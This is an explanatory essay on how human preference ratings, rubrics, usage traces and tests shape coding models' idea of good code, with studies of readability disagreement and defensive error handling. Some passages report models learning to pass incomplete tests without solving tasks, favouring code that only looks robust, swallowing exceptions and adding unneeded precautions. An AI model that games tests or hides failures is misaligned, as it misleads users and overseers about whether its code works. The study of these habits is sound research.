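# Whose idea of good code do coding models learn from human feedback?

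## How judgements about code become a training signal

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. Companies train one in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and source code, so it picks up programming as people practise it, including their bad habits. In the second, the company trains it on feedback about its own output, so that it produces the sort of code the company wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a coding assistant to explain why the second stage is needed. The assistant should know common programming mistakes to be able to correct them, but when it writes code it should lean towards the good code that may be rare in its training data. Somebody has to judge which code is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,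 the method that gave the second stage its usual name, a person compares a model's answers and says which is better.

### One request, two programs

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function that reads a server's port from a configuration file. The port is the number that directs an incoming connection to the right program on a machine, and the configuration file lists settings such as `port = 9000`. In both candidates below, `config` holds the settings loaded from the file.

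Version A:

```python
def read_port(config): return int(config["port"])
```

Version B:

```python
def read_port(config):
    """Return the port the server should listen on.

    Falls back to 8080 if no valid port is configured.
    """
    try:
        # Look up the configured port.
        value = config["port"]
        # Check that the value has a usable type.
        if not isinstance(value, (int, str)):
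            raise TypeError("port must be a number or digits")
        # Convert the value to an integer.
        return int(value)
    except Exception:
        # Use the default port.
        return 8080
```

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, a description for anyone who uses the function. The lines that begin with `#` are comments, which the computer ignores. If any error arises between the `try` and `except` lines, the function returns 8080.

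With `port = 9000` in the file, both versions return 9000. If someone mistypes this as `prot = 9000`, Version A stops with an error that names the missing `port` entry. The server does not start, so whoever launched it learns of the problem immediately. Version B discards the same error and returns 8080, so the server starts and appears healthy but listens on the wrong port. Connections to port 9000 fail, and because the logs contain nothing about the configuration file, whoever investigates will probably start with the network.

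A is probably the better program for a server. The programmer James Shore has argued for "failing fast", that is, stopping at the first sign of a fault, and in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, Shore (2005) explains that this advice assumed a file that only developers edit, as is common on servers. The case for B is stronger in a desktop program whose manual gives a default port of 8080. When the entry is absent, B uses that default, while A won't start even though the user has done nothing wrong. But where users edit the file, Shore still wants the program to fail fast, with a friendlier interface, such as a scanner that reports every problem in the file together. The right choice depends on who edits the file and what the documentation says, and neither can be learned from the code.

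### From a choice to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic form of the training procedure, which OpenAI used to build the InstructGPT models. The procedure starts with a request and several answers from the model. A rater (many papers write "labeler" or "annotator") ranks the answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this, chose them by a screening test, gave them written instructions, and showed them between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request and a label for the preferred one. In the port example, the pair is A and B, and the label might be "B".

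The pairs then serve to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out one number. Training adjusts it until, as often as possible, the preferred answer in a pair gets the higher number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

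$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The predicted chance that a rater picks B is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when B is one point ahead, and 88% when B is two points ahead.

In the last step, the coding model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers without human review, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the coding model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for answers fairly similar to those it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 requests for the reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for this step. If the raters had tended to prefer programs like B, the reward model could learn to give high scores to docstrings and catch-all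 error handling, and the coding model could then learn to include them when answering requests that no rater saw.

A preference pair carries very little information about the rater's judgement. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook chapter *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but training commonly uses only which answer they chose. A rater who picks an answer for its docstring and another who picks it for its fallback produce the same label.

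Raters also don't always agree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the reward model still had to turn their choices into a single score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result represents the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The requests in the study were mostly for ordinary prose and very rarely for code, so although the paper is good evidence of how the procedure works, it tells us little about what raters want from a program.

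Direct preference optimisation reaches the same end without a separate reward model. It needs the same preference pairs and a frozen copy of the starting model, which serves as a reference. For each answer, the method compares the probability that the model in training assigns to it with the probability under the reference, and treats the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant, as the answer's score. Rafailov and colleagues put those scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the model to minimise

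$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\right), \qquad \text{with } s = \beta \, (\ln p - \ln p_0) \text{ for each answer}$$

where $s_w$ is the score of the preferred answer, $s_l$ that of the rejected one, $p$ an answer's probability under the model in training, $p_0$ its probability under the reference, and $\beta$ a number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. The original experiments concerned sentiment, summaries and dialogue. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) applies the method to code, and treats tasks with a checkable best solution separately from tasks without one. The port function belongs with the latter until somebody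 says what should happen when the entry is missing. Dropping the reward model does nothing to settle whose preferences count, since the rater's label still decides which program becomes more likely.

### Four sources of feedback

The clearest human judgements of code come from paid comparisons, in which a person looks at two programs and picks one. These comparisons are expensive and mostly private. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Pairs sold or published as preference data do not always record a human choice. *CodeScaler* (2026), for example, describes 52,574 pairs in which the "preferred" program passed every test and the "rejected" one failed at least one. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance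 between human labels and labels from other AI models for the newest models.

A rubric score rates an answer against a written list of criteria, which are often weighted. A rubric for the port function might list "reports a missing entry clearly" as essential. Whether the score is a human judgement of the code depends on who wrote the criteria and who applied them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which deals with medicine and science, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each request. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models propose criteria, which are then merged. Software checks some of them mechanically, and an AI judge, a language model in the rater's place, assesses the rest. A company could use such a system to score code without anyone reading it.

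Traces of use are records of what developers do with a suggestion, such as accepting, editing or deleting it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on them directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab, the feature that proposes a developer's next edit. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$. This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that.

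*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two more signals used for Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks: whether an edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. All these signals reflect some human judgement, but not much. A developer who accepts version B may have read every line, or may have just wanted to move on. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a misspelt configuration entry may not be noticed until months later.

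Test-based reward uses test results instead of opinions of the code. The training system runs the program against a set of tests and gives 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that this depends on the tests being complete and their expected results being trustworthy. But tests are often incomplete. *TritonRL* (2025) warns that they tend to miss unusual inputs or parts of the requirement, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the task.

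The port function shows how human norms re-enter through the choice of tests. If every test uses a well-formed file, A and B both earn 1. If a test expects an error when the entry is missing, B drops to 0, but if it expects 8080, A drops to 0 instead. Whoever writes the test decides which program is rewarded, even though nobody has judged the code itself. Comments, names and layout have no effect on the reward. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, gives readability and idiomatic style as the reason for adding human preferences on top of tests, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) likewise argues that benchmarks that only run the code miss much of real programming.

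Current training mixes these sources. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for "correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles", with extra rewards for coding style. During training, the company watched for unwanted habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of its own reasoning in comments. Cursor does most of its training in simulated coding environments, so the share of the training signal that comes directly from people may be modest. But somebody had to decide to reward succinctness, which favours A, and to decide what counts as a principle of software engineering, which might favour either.

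### The qualities in dispute

Functional correctness means that code does what its specification requires on every input the specification covers. The international standard on software quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines it in terms of accurate results for the intended users. The request for the port function did not cover a missing entry, so neither version is incorrect on that input until someone completes the specification.

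Maintainability is how easily and safely other people can change the code later. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary of that standard, refers to modification by "the intended maintainers", and code that one team finds easy to change may well confuse another.

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, define readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand" and collect ratings of it. Other researchers set comprehension tasks or apply formulas to the text of the code. These three methods may not measure the same thing.

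A defensive check is code that guards against bad input or failure. Version B has two, the type test and the clause that catches every exception. Version A has none and relies on the programming language to raise the error.

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) stress that coverage guarantees only that a test ran the code, not that the test checked it correctly. For example, a single test with `port = 9000` covers all of version A without trying a misspelt entry.

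On a quick read, B looks better because it has a description and comments and seems to handle errors. Such features make up a program's apparent quality, since they make code seem good whether or not it is correct or easy to maintain. The rater notices them at once but doesn't see the server, the typing mistake or the colleague who will have to find it. Whose norms, then, determine the choice between A and B, and does that choice reflect anything beyond appearance?

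## How far programmers agree about readability and comments

If programmers agreed about what makes code readable, it would matter little which programmers a company asked to choose between the two port functions. Researchers began measuring that agreement long before anyone trained a coding model on preferences. They usually find some, and people who work on the same code may agree more. But ratings, comprehension tests and formulas can give different results for the same code.

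### Ratings and the formulas built on them

Buse and Weimer asked 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia to score the same 100 snippets of Java, each about eight lines long, from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). They deliberately left "readable" undefined to capture the students' own intuitions. They measured agreement by the rank correlation between each student's scores and everyone's average, which is 1 when both put the snippets in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.55, which Buse and Weimer interpreted as significant agreement, "but not to an overwhelming extent".

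Two students picked at random would probably have agreed less than that, since averaging over 120 people smooths out individual quirks. The software blog Shape of Code (2012) measured how well the students' ratings of 100 snippets agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha stayed below 0.5 even without the most contested snippets, and it was lowest among students in the earliest year of study. Buse and Weimer also saw agreement rise with experience, except among graduate students. They suspected that the graduates' more varied backgrounds might be the reason. If so, some of the agreement among undergraduates came from taking the same courses.

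Students disagreed sharply about some snippets. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, reprint one from Buse and Weimer's collection that some students gave 5 and others gave 1. The students who gave it 5 may have liked that it is only four lines long, but it has no indentation and uses names like `jj_scanpos`.

Buse and Weimer then used the ratings to train a formula that estimates whether people would find a snippet readable. It uses features that a program can count, such as the length of lines and the number of names on each. Its output had a correlation of 0.71 with the average rating, compared with 0.55 for the typical student. But the formula was trained to predict that average, so its higher correlation doesn't make it a better judge than a student. Buse and Weimer say that averaging leaves out the factors "that arise largely from personal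 preference".

Vitale and colleagues sorted individual readability ratings into unreadable, neutral and readable, then checked how often a general-purpose model could predict a particular person's rating. It was right about 64% of the time on one collection of ratings and 47% on another. An ideal predictor that always gave the majority's answer did little better, so most of the errors come from disagreement among the raters, and improving the model would not remove them. The same limit applies to any system that gives each program a single score.

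Taste does not explain all of this disagreement. Vitale and colleagues also looked for ratings in which the same person seemed to contradict themselves, with nothing in the code to explain the difference. They concluded that up to 32% of the ratings in Buse and Weimer's collection might be of this kind. A single round of ratings therefore cannot show whether two raters disagree because they hold different standards or because one of them was careless.

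Comments alone predicted the students' readability ratings less well than blank lines did. They had about a third of the predictive power of the strongest feature, the number of names per line. Buse and Weimer's explanation is that programmers tend to comment code that is already hard to read, so the help from the comments and the difficulty of the code roughly cancel. They also warn against using the formula as advice. Blank lines go with high ratings, but adding five after every line of a program would not necessarily raise its rating.

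### Code that reads well and is still misunderstood

A rating records how easy code seems. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested whether people understood the code they read. The 63 participants, mostly students but including 13 professional developers, studied methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) from ten Java systems. Participants could browse the surrounding code and the web. When they said they had understood a method, the researchers hid it and asked three questions, such as what an abbreviation stood for or what a call to another method did.

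The researchers collected 444 of these evaluations and compared them with 121 measurements of the code, its documentation and the participant's experience. The measurements included the features used in earlier readability formulas, including Buse and Weimer's. None had even a medium correlation with claimed or actual understanding, and the strongest correlation was 0.16 in absolute value. Combining many measurements raised the correlation with actual understanding to 0.37, but the predictions were still off by about one question in three. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an earlier experiment that had linked some measurements of code to understanding. It used the same code with different students, and the link did not reappear.

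In about a fifth of Scalabrino and colleagues' evaluations, participants said they understood the method but then answered at most one of the three questions correctly. If asked to rate the code, these participants might well have called it readable.

One of the paper's examples shows how a formula's readability score, a developer's rating and a developer's understanding of the same code can differ. Four lines of Java create a web client, fetch the stored cookies for an address with `getCookie(url)`, write them to a log and attach them to a request. Scalabrino and colleagues expect both a developer and the existing formulas to call the code readable, because the lines are short and the names are sensible. But a developer who doesn't know the library cannot tell whether `getCookie` returns nothing, raises an error or has some side effect when there is no cookie to fetch, and a comprehension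 question would reveal this. If five blank lines were added after each of the four, a formula that counts blank lines in the code's favour may give it a higher score, while most people would probably rate it lower. The developer's knowledge of `getCookie` would not change. Raters who compare two programs for a preference pair give only their judgement of the code, and their understanding of it isn't tested.

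Programmers nevertheless believe that readability and comments help them understand code. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers about four of the methods, and four of the five mentioned readability and the presence of comments. All five complained about the lack of comments or internal documentation in the method that participants had understood least. Four of them failed to understand that method, but one of those four still called it understandable. The researchers suggest that unreadable code may tire people over a working day without slowing them on a single method, an effect their experiment could not have detected.

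Results on the three questions also depended on the reader, varying slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Judging from the interviews, background knowledge was one reason. Developers who knew the database language SQL found a method about SQL dialects easy, while one who didn't know SQL worked through it more slowly.

### Agreement within one team

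For *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked 390 programmers to assess the readability of 120 AI-generated Java snippets. Their judgements had only a limited correlation with the scores from existing readability formulas. The programmers, who came from very different companies, also didn't agree much with one another.

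In *Assessing Consensus of Developers’ Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked ten Java developers who had all worked on a shared codebase at JetBrains to rate the same 30 snippets from the earlier material. This time agreement looked good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that all the differences in ratings came from the snippets, not the raters. Sergeyuk and colleagues think the shared codebase is the likely reason. They add that it may be possible to align a model's style only within one company or a group of developers with similar views.

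The earlier survey had many missing ratings, which may have made its agreement look worse than it was. An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of either one rater or the whole group's average, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't say which they calculated. If 0.78 is for the average of ten people, the standard conversion gives about 0.26 for a single developer, which is no better than the students' result.

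Their list of what makes code readable came from interviews with developers. Most of the twelve items have a good end and a bad end, such as clear or confusing names and concise or overly long code. Explanation is an exception because developers called code unreadable when it explained either too little or too much, and readable when it fell in between. A preference for more comments therefore depends on how many there are already. The same person may want comments added to a bare function and removed from one that has a comment on every line. Instructions that simply tell raters to reward comments don't account for this.

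### Three experts, two programs

The most direct evidence on comments comes from Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They assembled 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. Both programs in a pair solve the same problem, and they differ along one of four axes:

- commenting, the share of lines that are comments;
- modularity, the number of separate functions and modules relative to the length of the code;
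- complexity, meaning how fast the program's demands on time and memory grow with the size of its input;
- readability, as scored by a formula that the researchers put together from several existing measures.

They hired 73 people with a software engineering background and a computer science degree through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. To qualify, candidates had to identify correctly which program in each of eight pairs had, for example, more comments. Three of the experts then rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to lean one way. For each pair, Mokhova and colleagues took the average gap between the experts' ratings, and then averaged over all the pairs:

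$$a_i = \frac{|h_{i1}-h_{i2}| + |h_{i1}-h_{i3}| + |h_{i2}-h_{i3}|}{3}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

Here $h_{i1}$, $h_{i2}$ and $h_{i3}$ are the three ratings of pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. If the experts answer 1, 2 and 4, the gaps are 1, 3 and 2, so the pair's disagreement is their average, 2. Perfect agreement gives 0. The highest possible value is 3.33, when two experts choose one end of the scale and the third chooses the other.

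Over all pairs, $D$ was 1.74. The gaps between three ratings always add up to twice the distance between the highest and the lowest, so that distance averaged one and a half times $D$, or 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Three experts who all prefer the same program can be at most 2 points apart, since their ratings all lie between 0 and 2 or between 3 and 5. The average can exceed 2 only if the experts sometimes preferred different programs, and the amount by which it exceeds 2 sets a minimum for how often they did.

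| Axis | Mean disagreement ($D$) | Average distance from lowest to highest rating | Least possible share of pairs with experts on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 | 2.9 | 30% |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 2.7 | 24% |
| Complexity | 1.67 | 2.5 | 17% |
| Readability | 1.49 | 2.2 | 8% |
| All pairs | 1.74 | 2.6 | 20% |

The true shares are almost certainly higher, because the minimum assumes that whenever experts disagreed, they did so by as much as the scale allows. On commenting, the experts' disagreement averaged 1.93, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if three people rolled a die for every pair. The experts may still have answered consistently, since one who always wants comments and another who never does would also produce large gaps. But a company that collected a single rating for each of these pairs would get labels that depended heavily on who rated which pair.

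The commenting pairs also tested a particular kind of comment. Mokhova and colleagues took programs with few comments and had a small language model, CodeGemma-7B, write heavily commented versions, which they then reviewed by hand. In the example they print, a comment saying that the function returns 0 if `n` is 1 appears directly above the lines that do this. An expert who likes comments that give reasons but dislikes comments that repeat the code had no way to express that view. The results concern the quantity of comments and don't show whether comments help or hinder people in spotting mistakes.

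The lower figure for readability doesn't prove that experts share an idea of readable code either. They may have agreed, or the two programs may have differed so little that everyone stayed near the middle of the scale. On every axis, the experts saw labels showing which program had, say, minimal commenting and which had extensive commenting. Ordinary raters don't see such labels and may not notice the difference. All the code was in Python, and the programs were short enough for the researchers to expect about 90 ratings an hour, or 40 seconds per pair. People who have to maintain a large system might answer differently.

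A separate survey suggests why experts disagree. Mokhova and colleagues asked 25 software engineers, most of whom write code mainly for companies, what determines their choices on each axis. The engineers said their choices on all four axes depend on the requirements of the project and the company. The rating task asked experts which program they would choose in their daily work without specifying a project or company, so each expert had different work to think of. The request for the port function also leaves out the project and the company.

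### Models faced with the same pairs

Mokhova and colleagues also tested 13 language models on the pairs. In one session, a model chose between two descriptions of how to solve a given problem, such as with minimal or extensive commenting. In another, it chose between the two programs. Among the three commercial models, the two choices matched in 25% of cases for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random choices would match half the time, so these models often favoured one style when it was described and the opposite style when they saw the code. The paper's "GPT-5" is gpt-5-mini, a smaller variant, and the results may not hold for the full model or for newer models.

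Some open models looked far more coherent. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it kept choosing the same position. This tendency to choose an option because of where it appears is called position bias. It can look like consistency because a model that always answers "A" gives the same answer every time. After a swap, GPT-5-mini stayed with the same option in 63% of cases, Gemini in 55% and Claude in 35%.

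Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' six-point scale. GPT-5-mini chose each point on the scale about as often as people did, especially on the readability pairs, but it did badly on individual pairs. Its ratings differed from the mean of the three experts by 1.85 points on average, and by 2.31 points on commenting. Comparing only the overall proportions would not have revealed this disagreement.

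These distances from the experts' mean ratings aren't comparable to the experts' 1.74, which measures how far the experts differ from one another. They can also overstate how well a model agrees with the experts. Qwen3-Coder-30B came closest to the experts' means, at 1.25 points, but its ratings on the readability pairs had almost no correlation with theirs (0.02, compared with 0.32 for Claude).

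Mokhova and colleagues read GPT-5-mini's reasons for its choices on 20 complexity pairs where at least one expert had disagreed with it. They judged the reasoning brittle and too dependent on superficial features. That seems harsh in at least one case, where the model strongly preferred bubble sort, a slow textbook sorting method, to merge sort, which is normally much faster. One of its reasons was that this merge sort repeatedly removed the first item of a list, which is slow in Python. Two of the three experts had also leaned towards bubble sort.

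### Readability scores for model-written code

People disagree about readability and models judge it erratically, but a formula is easy to apply and always gives the same code the same score. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare human and model code on 2,735 Python tasks. Of these, 1,000 came from open-source projects and the rest from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The human code dated from before 2022, when few programmers used language models, and for each puzzle it was the solution with the most upvotes. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3, wrote the model code.

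Model code scored higher than the matching human code in 57% of comparisons on the project tasks and 51% on the puzzles. Results varied by model. Gemini 3's code scored higher on 65% of the project tasks, while GPT-5's did so on only 42% of the puzzles. Over all 13,263 comparisons, the advantage was statistically significant but small, and Ye and colleagues describe the two as broadly comparable.

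A higher score does not establish that programmers would prefer the model's code. Ye and colleagues trained their formula on 360 snippets that people had labelled as readable or not, and it matched those labels only about three-quarters of the time. A lead of a few percentage points could therefore come from some habit of the models that the formula happens to score highly. The score also does not show that a colleague would understand the code, since Scalabrino and colleagues found that such measurements predicted understanding poorly. It is not evidence of correctness either. The researchers discarded puzzle solutions that failed their tests, but the project tasks, where the models did best, had no tests.

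Code with similar scores can also have different faults. Two of the authors examined 1,000 pairs by hand, using the best-scoring model version for each task. When the human code scored lower, it most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style, and redundant comments were rare. When the model code scored lower, its most common faults were needless complexity and redundant comments. The annotators were explaining why code had scored lower under the formula, so their work can't confirm that the formula was right. But it fits what the JetBrains developers said about explanation, with people tending to give too little and models too much.

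The annotators also found model code padded with blank lines that separated nothing. Ye and colleagues included blank lines among the candidate features for their formula, and in Buse and Weimer's data blank lines correlated with high ratings. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from padding that the annotators listed as a fault.

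## Why defensive checks and test coverage are contested

Unlike comments and blank lines, defensive checks change what a program does when something goes wrong, and programmers have argued about them for decades. They also argue about how much testing is enough, and whether test coverage, the usual measure, means much.

### Whether to check, and what to do next

Meyer (1992), creator of the Eiffel programming language, describes defensive programming as textbook advice to put as many checks as possible into every module, even checks that the calling code has already made. The best argument for it is that people who didn't write the code will later change it, and a fix in one place may break an assumption in another. Softpanorama, a personal website, therefore recommends that a routine check its parameters before doing anything else, and describes the overhead as negligible in most systems.

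Meyer's alternative is design by contract. Each routine has a precondition, which its caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine then guarantees. The routine that opens a connection might require a whole number between 1 and 65535. If the caller is responsible for that, a second check inside the routine adds code to maintain and makes it less clear whose job the check was. Code that handles failures runs only when something has already gone wrong, so it tends to get little testing and may contain faults too.

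But a contract can't guarantee that a person will type valid values into a configuration file, so even under design by contract a program has to check input as it comes in. In the lecture slides *Specification of methods*, Norvell (2009) calls contracts and defensive programming complementary, because programmers can tell from the contract which checks to write. Whether a full check is worthwhile then depends on factors such as confidence in the code and how serious an error would be.

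Shore's advice to fail fast is also compatible with checks. *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a popular handbook excerpted by InformIT, recommends checking often and terminating the program if something goes wrong. A defensive programmer and a fail-fast programmer may write the same check and disagree only about what the program should do when it fails. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) gives two reasons to raise an error at that point: the calling code can respond to it, and the failure doesn't surface later somewhere hard to diagnose.

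Version B of the port function checks its input, but its catch-all clause hides a failed check by returning 8080. The type test is also nearly redundant, because Python's `int()` already raises an error when it receives a list, and the clause turns that error into 8080 too. The test matters mainly for a decimal such as 9000.5, which `int()` would otherwise truncate to 9000.

Programming languages also have their own customs. Python programmers say that it is "easier to ask forgiveness than permission", meaning that code should try an operation and catch the specific error if it fails. This avoids the risk that, for example, a file might disappear between a check and the operation. A port function in this style would catch only `KeyError`, the error for a missing entry, so `port = abc` would still stop the program. But it would return 8080 for `prot = 9000`, because a misspelt entry raises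 the same error as a missing one.

Erlang, a language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has the motto "let it crash". An Erlang program consists of many isolated processes. When one reaches a state its programmer didn't foresee, it crashes and a supervisor process starts a new copy. Restarting works well for faults caused by unlucky timing or corrupted temporary data. It doesn't fix a misspelt setting in a configuration file, because each new copy reads the same file and crashes again until the supervisor reaches its restart limit. Raters who learned to program in Erlang and raters who learned where defensive checks are standard may each mark down code that the other group considers normal.

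For the port function, facts about the deployment settle most of the argument:

| Fact | Favours stopping with an error | Favours a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| What the manual promises | Every installation must set a port | The program uses 8080 if the entry is absent |
| Who sees the error | The engineer who starts the server | A user who has no idea the file exists |
| What a wrong port costs | Other programs silently lose their connection | Little, because the program displays the port it chose |
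| What happens after a stop | The old version of the server keeps running | The device sits in a field with nobody to restart it |

Sometimes a better check removes the conflict. Suppose the file may contain only two settings, `port` and `host`:

```python
def read_port(config):
    unknown = set(config) - {"port", "host"}
    if unknown:
        raise ValueError(f"unknown settings: {sorted(unknown)}")
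    return int(config.get("port", 8080))
```

This version uses 8080 when the entry is absent. If someone misspells the entry as `prot`, it stops with an error that names `prot`. This makes it both defensive and fail-fast, but it would be wrong for a file that several programs share, because it would reject the other programs' settings.

### Exception handling in model-written code

An exception is the error that Python and many other languages raise when an operation fails. In a post on X, Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case", and blamed their reinforcement learning. In an interview excerpt, *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he said that models kept adding try-catch statements to a personal project as if it were a production system, even though the project's assumptions were fine.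 This is one programmer's observation, but it suggests that the models were following a norm that made sense in other settings.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, tried to measure the habit with a scanner that looks for 15 ways code can hide its own failures, such as catching every exception and carrying on. Parris compared 955 files attributed to coding agents with 955 human files of similar size in the same languages (Python, JavaScript and TypeScript). The agents' files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings each, and the human files 0.242. The scanner counted 263 exception-handling failures in the agents' files and 185 in the human files.

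The difference varied by check. Human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and several checks came out about equal, so the scanner doesn't score all AI code as worse. But Parris designed the checks around the idea that AI code conceals failure, and matched the files by language and size, not by type of software. A flagged pattern may also be right in its context. For example, the scanner would probably flag version B even in a desktop program documented to use port 8080.

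*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles context better, using 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one fact that makes some precaution unnecessary, such as a type declaration that already excludes bad input. The fact is always given as a statement about the project, never as an instruction to leave out checks, so the agent has to infer that the precaution is unnecessary. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted every task three times, and an AI judge looked for unneeded precautions. Its verdicts matched human labels on 96.5% of the 200 runs that people also labelled.

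Even with the decisive fact in front of them, the models took the unneeded precaution in 11.2% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Claude Opus 5). The tasks most relevant to the port function are those where the project can rule out the failure altogether. In these tasks, models added guards, backups or other protection in 39.2% of runs when the failure was possible and in 30.2% when it wasn't. These figures include measures such as backup files and locks, so they overstate how often models write redundant guards into the code itself.

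Luo and colleagues also asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. Runs with an unneeded precaution averaged 2.58 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.85 for the others. Developers would have accepted the result unchanged in 38% of the runs with an unneeded precaution, compared with 78% of the others. Because the rating scale covered maintainability, running time and the corrections needed, the developers had reason to notice waste that a hurried rater might mistake for thoroughness.

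### Raters or tests?

Parris attributes the habit to raters, who reward code that looks robust. A rater who runs a program and sees it crash will mark it down heavily, but may not notice that another program returned a wrong answer. Over many comparisons, a model would learn to avoid visible failure.

Test-based reward could produce the same code without any rater. Consider the tests in which some operation fails. Let $f$ be the share of them that accept the fallback value and $e$ the share that require an error. Code that catches the exception passes with probability $f$ and code that lets it through passes with probability $e$, so training favours catching whenever

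$$f > e$$

Tests can encourage careless defensive checks as well as sensible ones. If one record in a hundred is malformed, a program that skips it can still pass a test of the other 99, while a program that stops passes nothing. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions for an agent to expect hidden tests on inputs beyond the reported example and to add only minimal guards, placed where data enters the program. The prompt also includes a warning that a check which rejects valid input is a new bug.

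Ordinary test suites may not strongly favor either version. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined the tests of 25 Python systems and found that only 21.4% of the methods they executed raised any exceptions. A typical method in that group raised one in about one call out of ten. If training tests are similar, most of them can't distinguish version A from version B.

Tests also do little to remove the habit once a model has it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 92.7% of the runs with an unneeded precaution still passed. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) likewise found that over-defensive runs succeed as often as the rest. It then added a penalty for over-defence to the reward, but on one class of tasks, 71% of the groups of attempts still had the same reward for every attempt. Training that compares attempts within a group gives the model nothing to learn from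 when the rewards are equal, and after 12 rounds the habit was no rarer. A model might therefore have picked up the habit from its original training text, rather than from raters or tests, and kept it because nothing in the later feedback discouraged it.

Parris proposes comparing a base model, which has had no feedback training, with a version trained on human feedback. That would show whether feedback training matters, but if the trained version had learned from both raters and tests, it wouldn't show which was responsible. A cleaner experiment would compare four copies of one base model: one trained on preference pairs, one on tests, one on both and one on neither. Researchers would then count swallowed exceptions on tasks whose specification requires an error. If raters are responsible, the copy trained on preferences should swallow exceptions and show other visible signs of care, such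 as reassuring log messages. If tests are responsible, the copy trained on tests should swallow exceptions, but less often when more of those tests require an error.

An easier experiment would show raters pairs of programs that differ only in error handling, and tell half of the raters how the program will be deployed. If the raters who aren't told don't favour the fallback, that would weaken Parris's explanation. The raters would have to be human, because AI judges may weigh robustness differently from developers. Luo and colleagues' ratings are already some evidence against the idea that experienced developers reward needless caution, but they provide little evidence about raters who see a short program for a minute.

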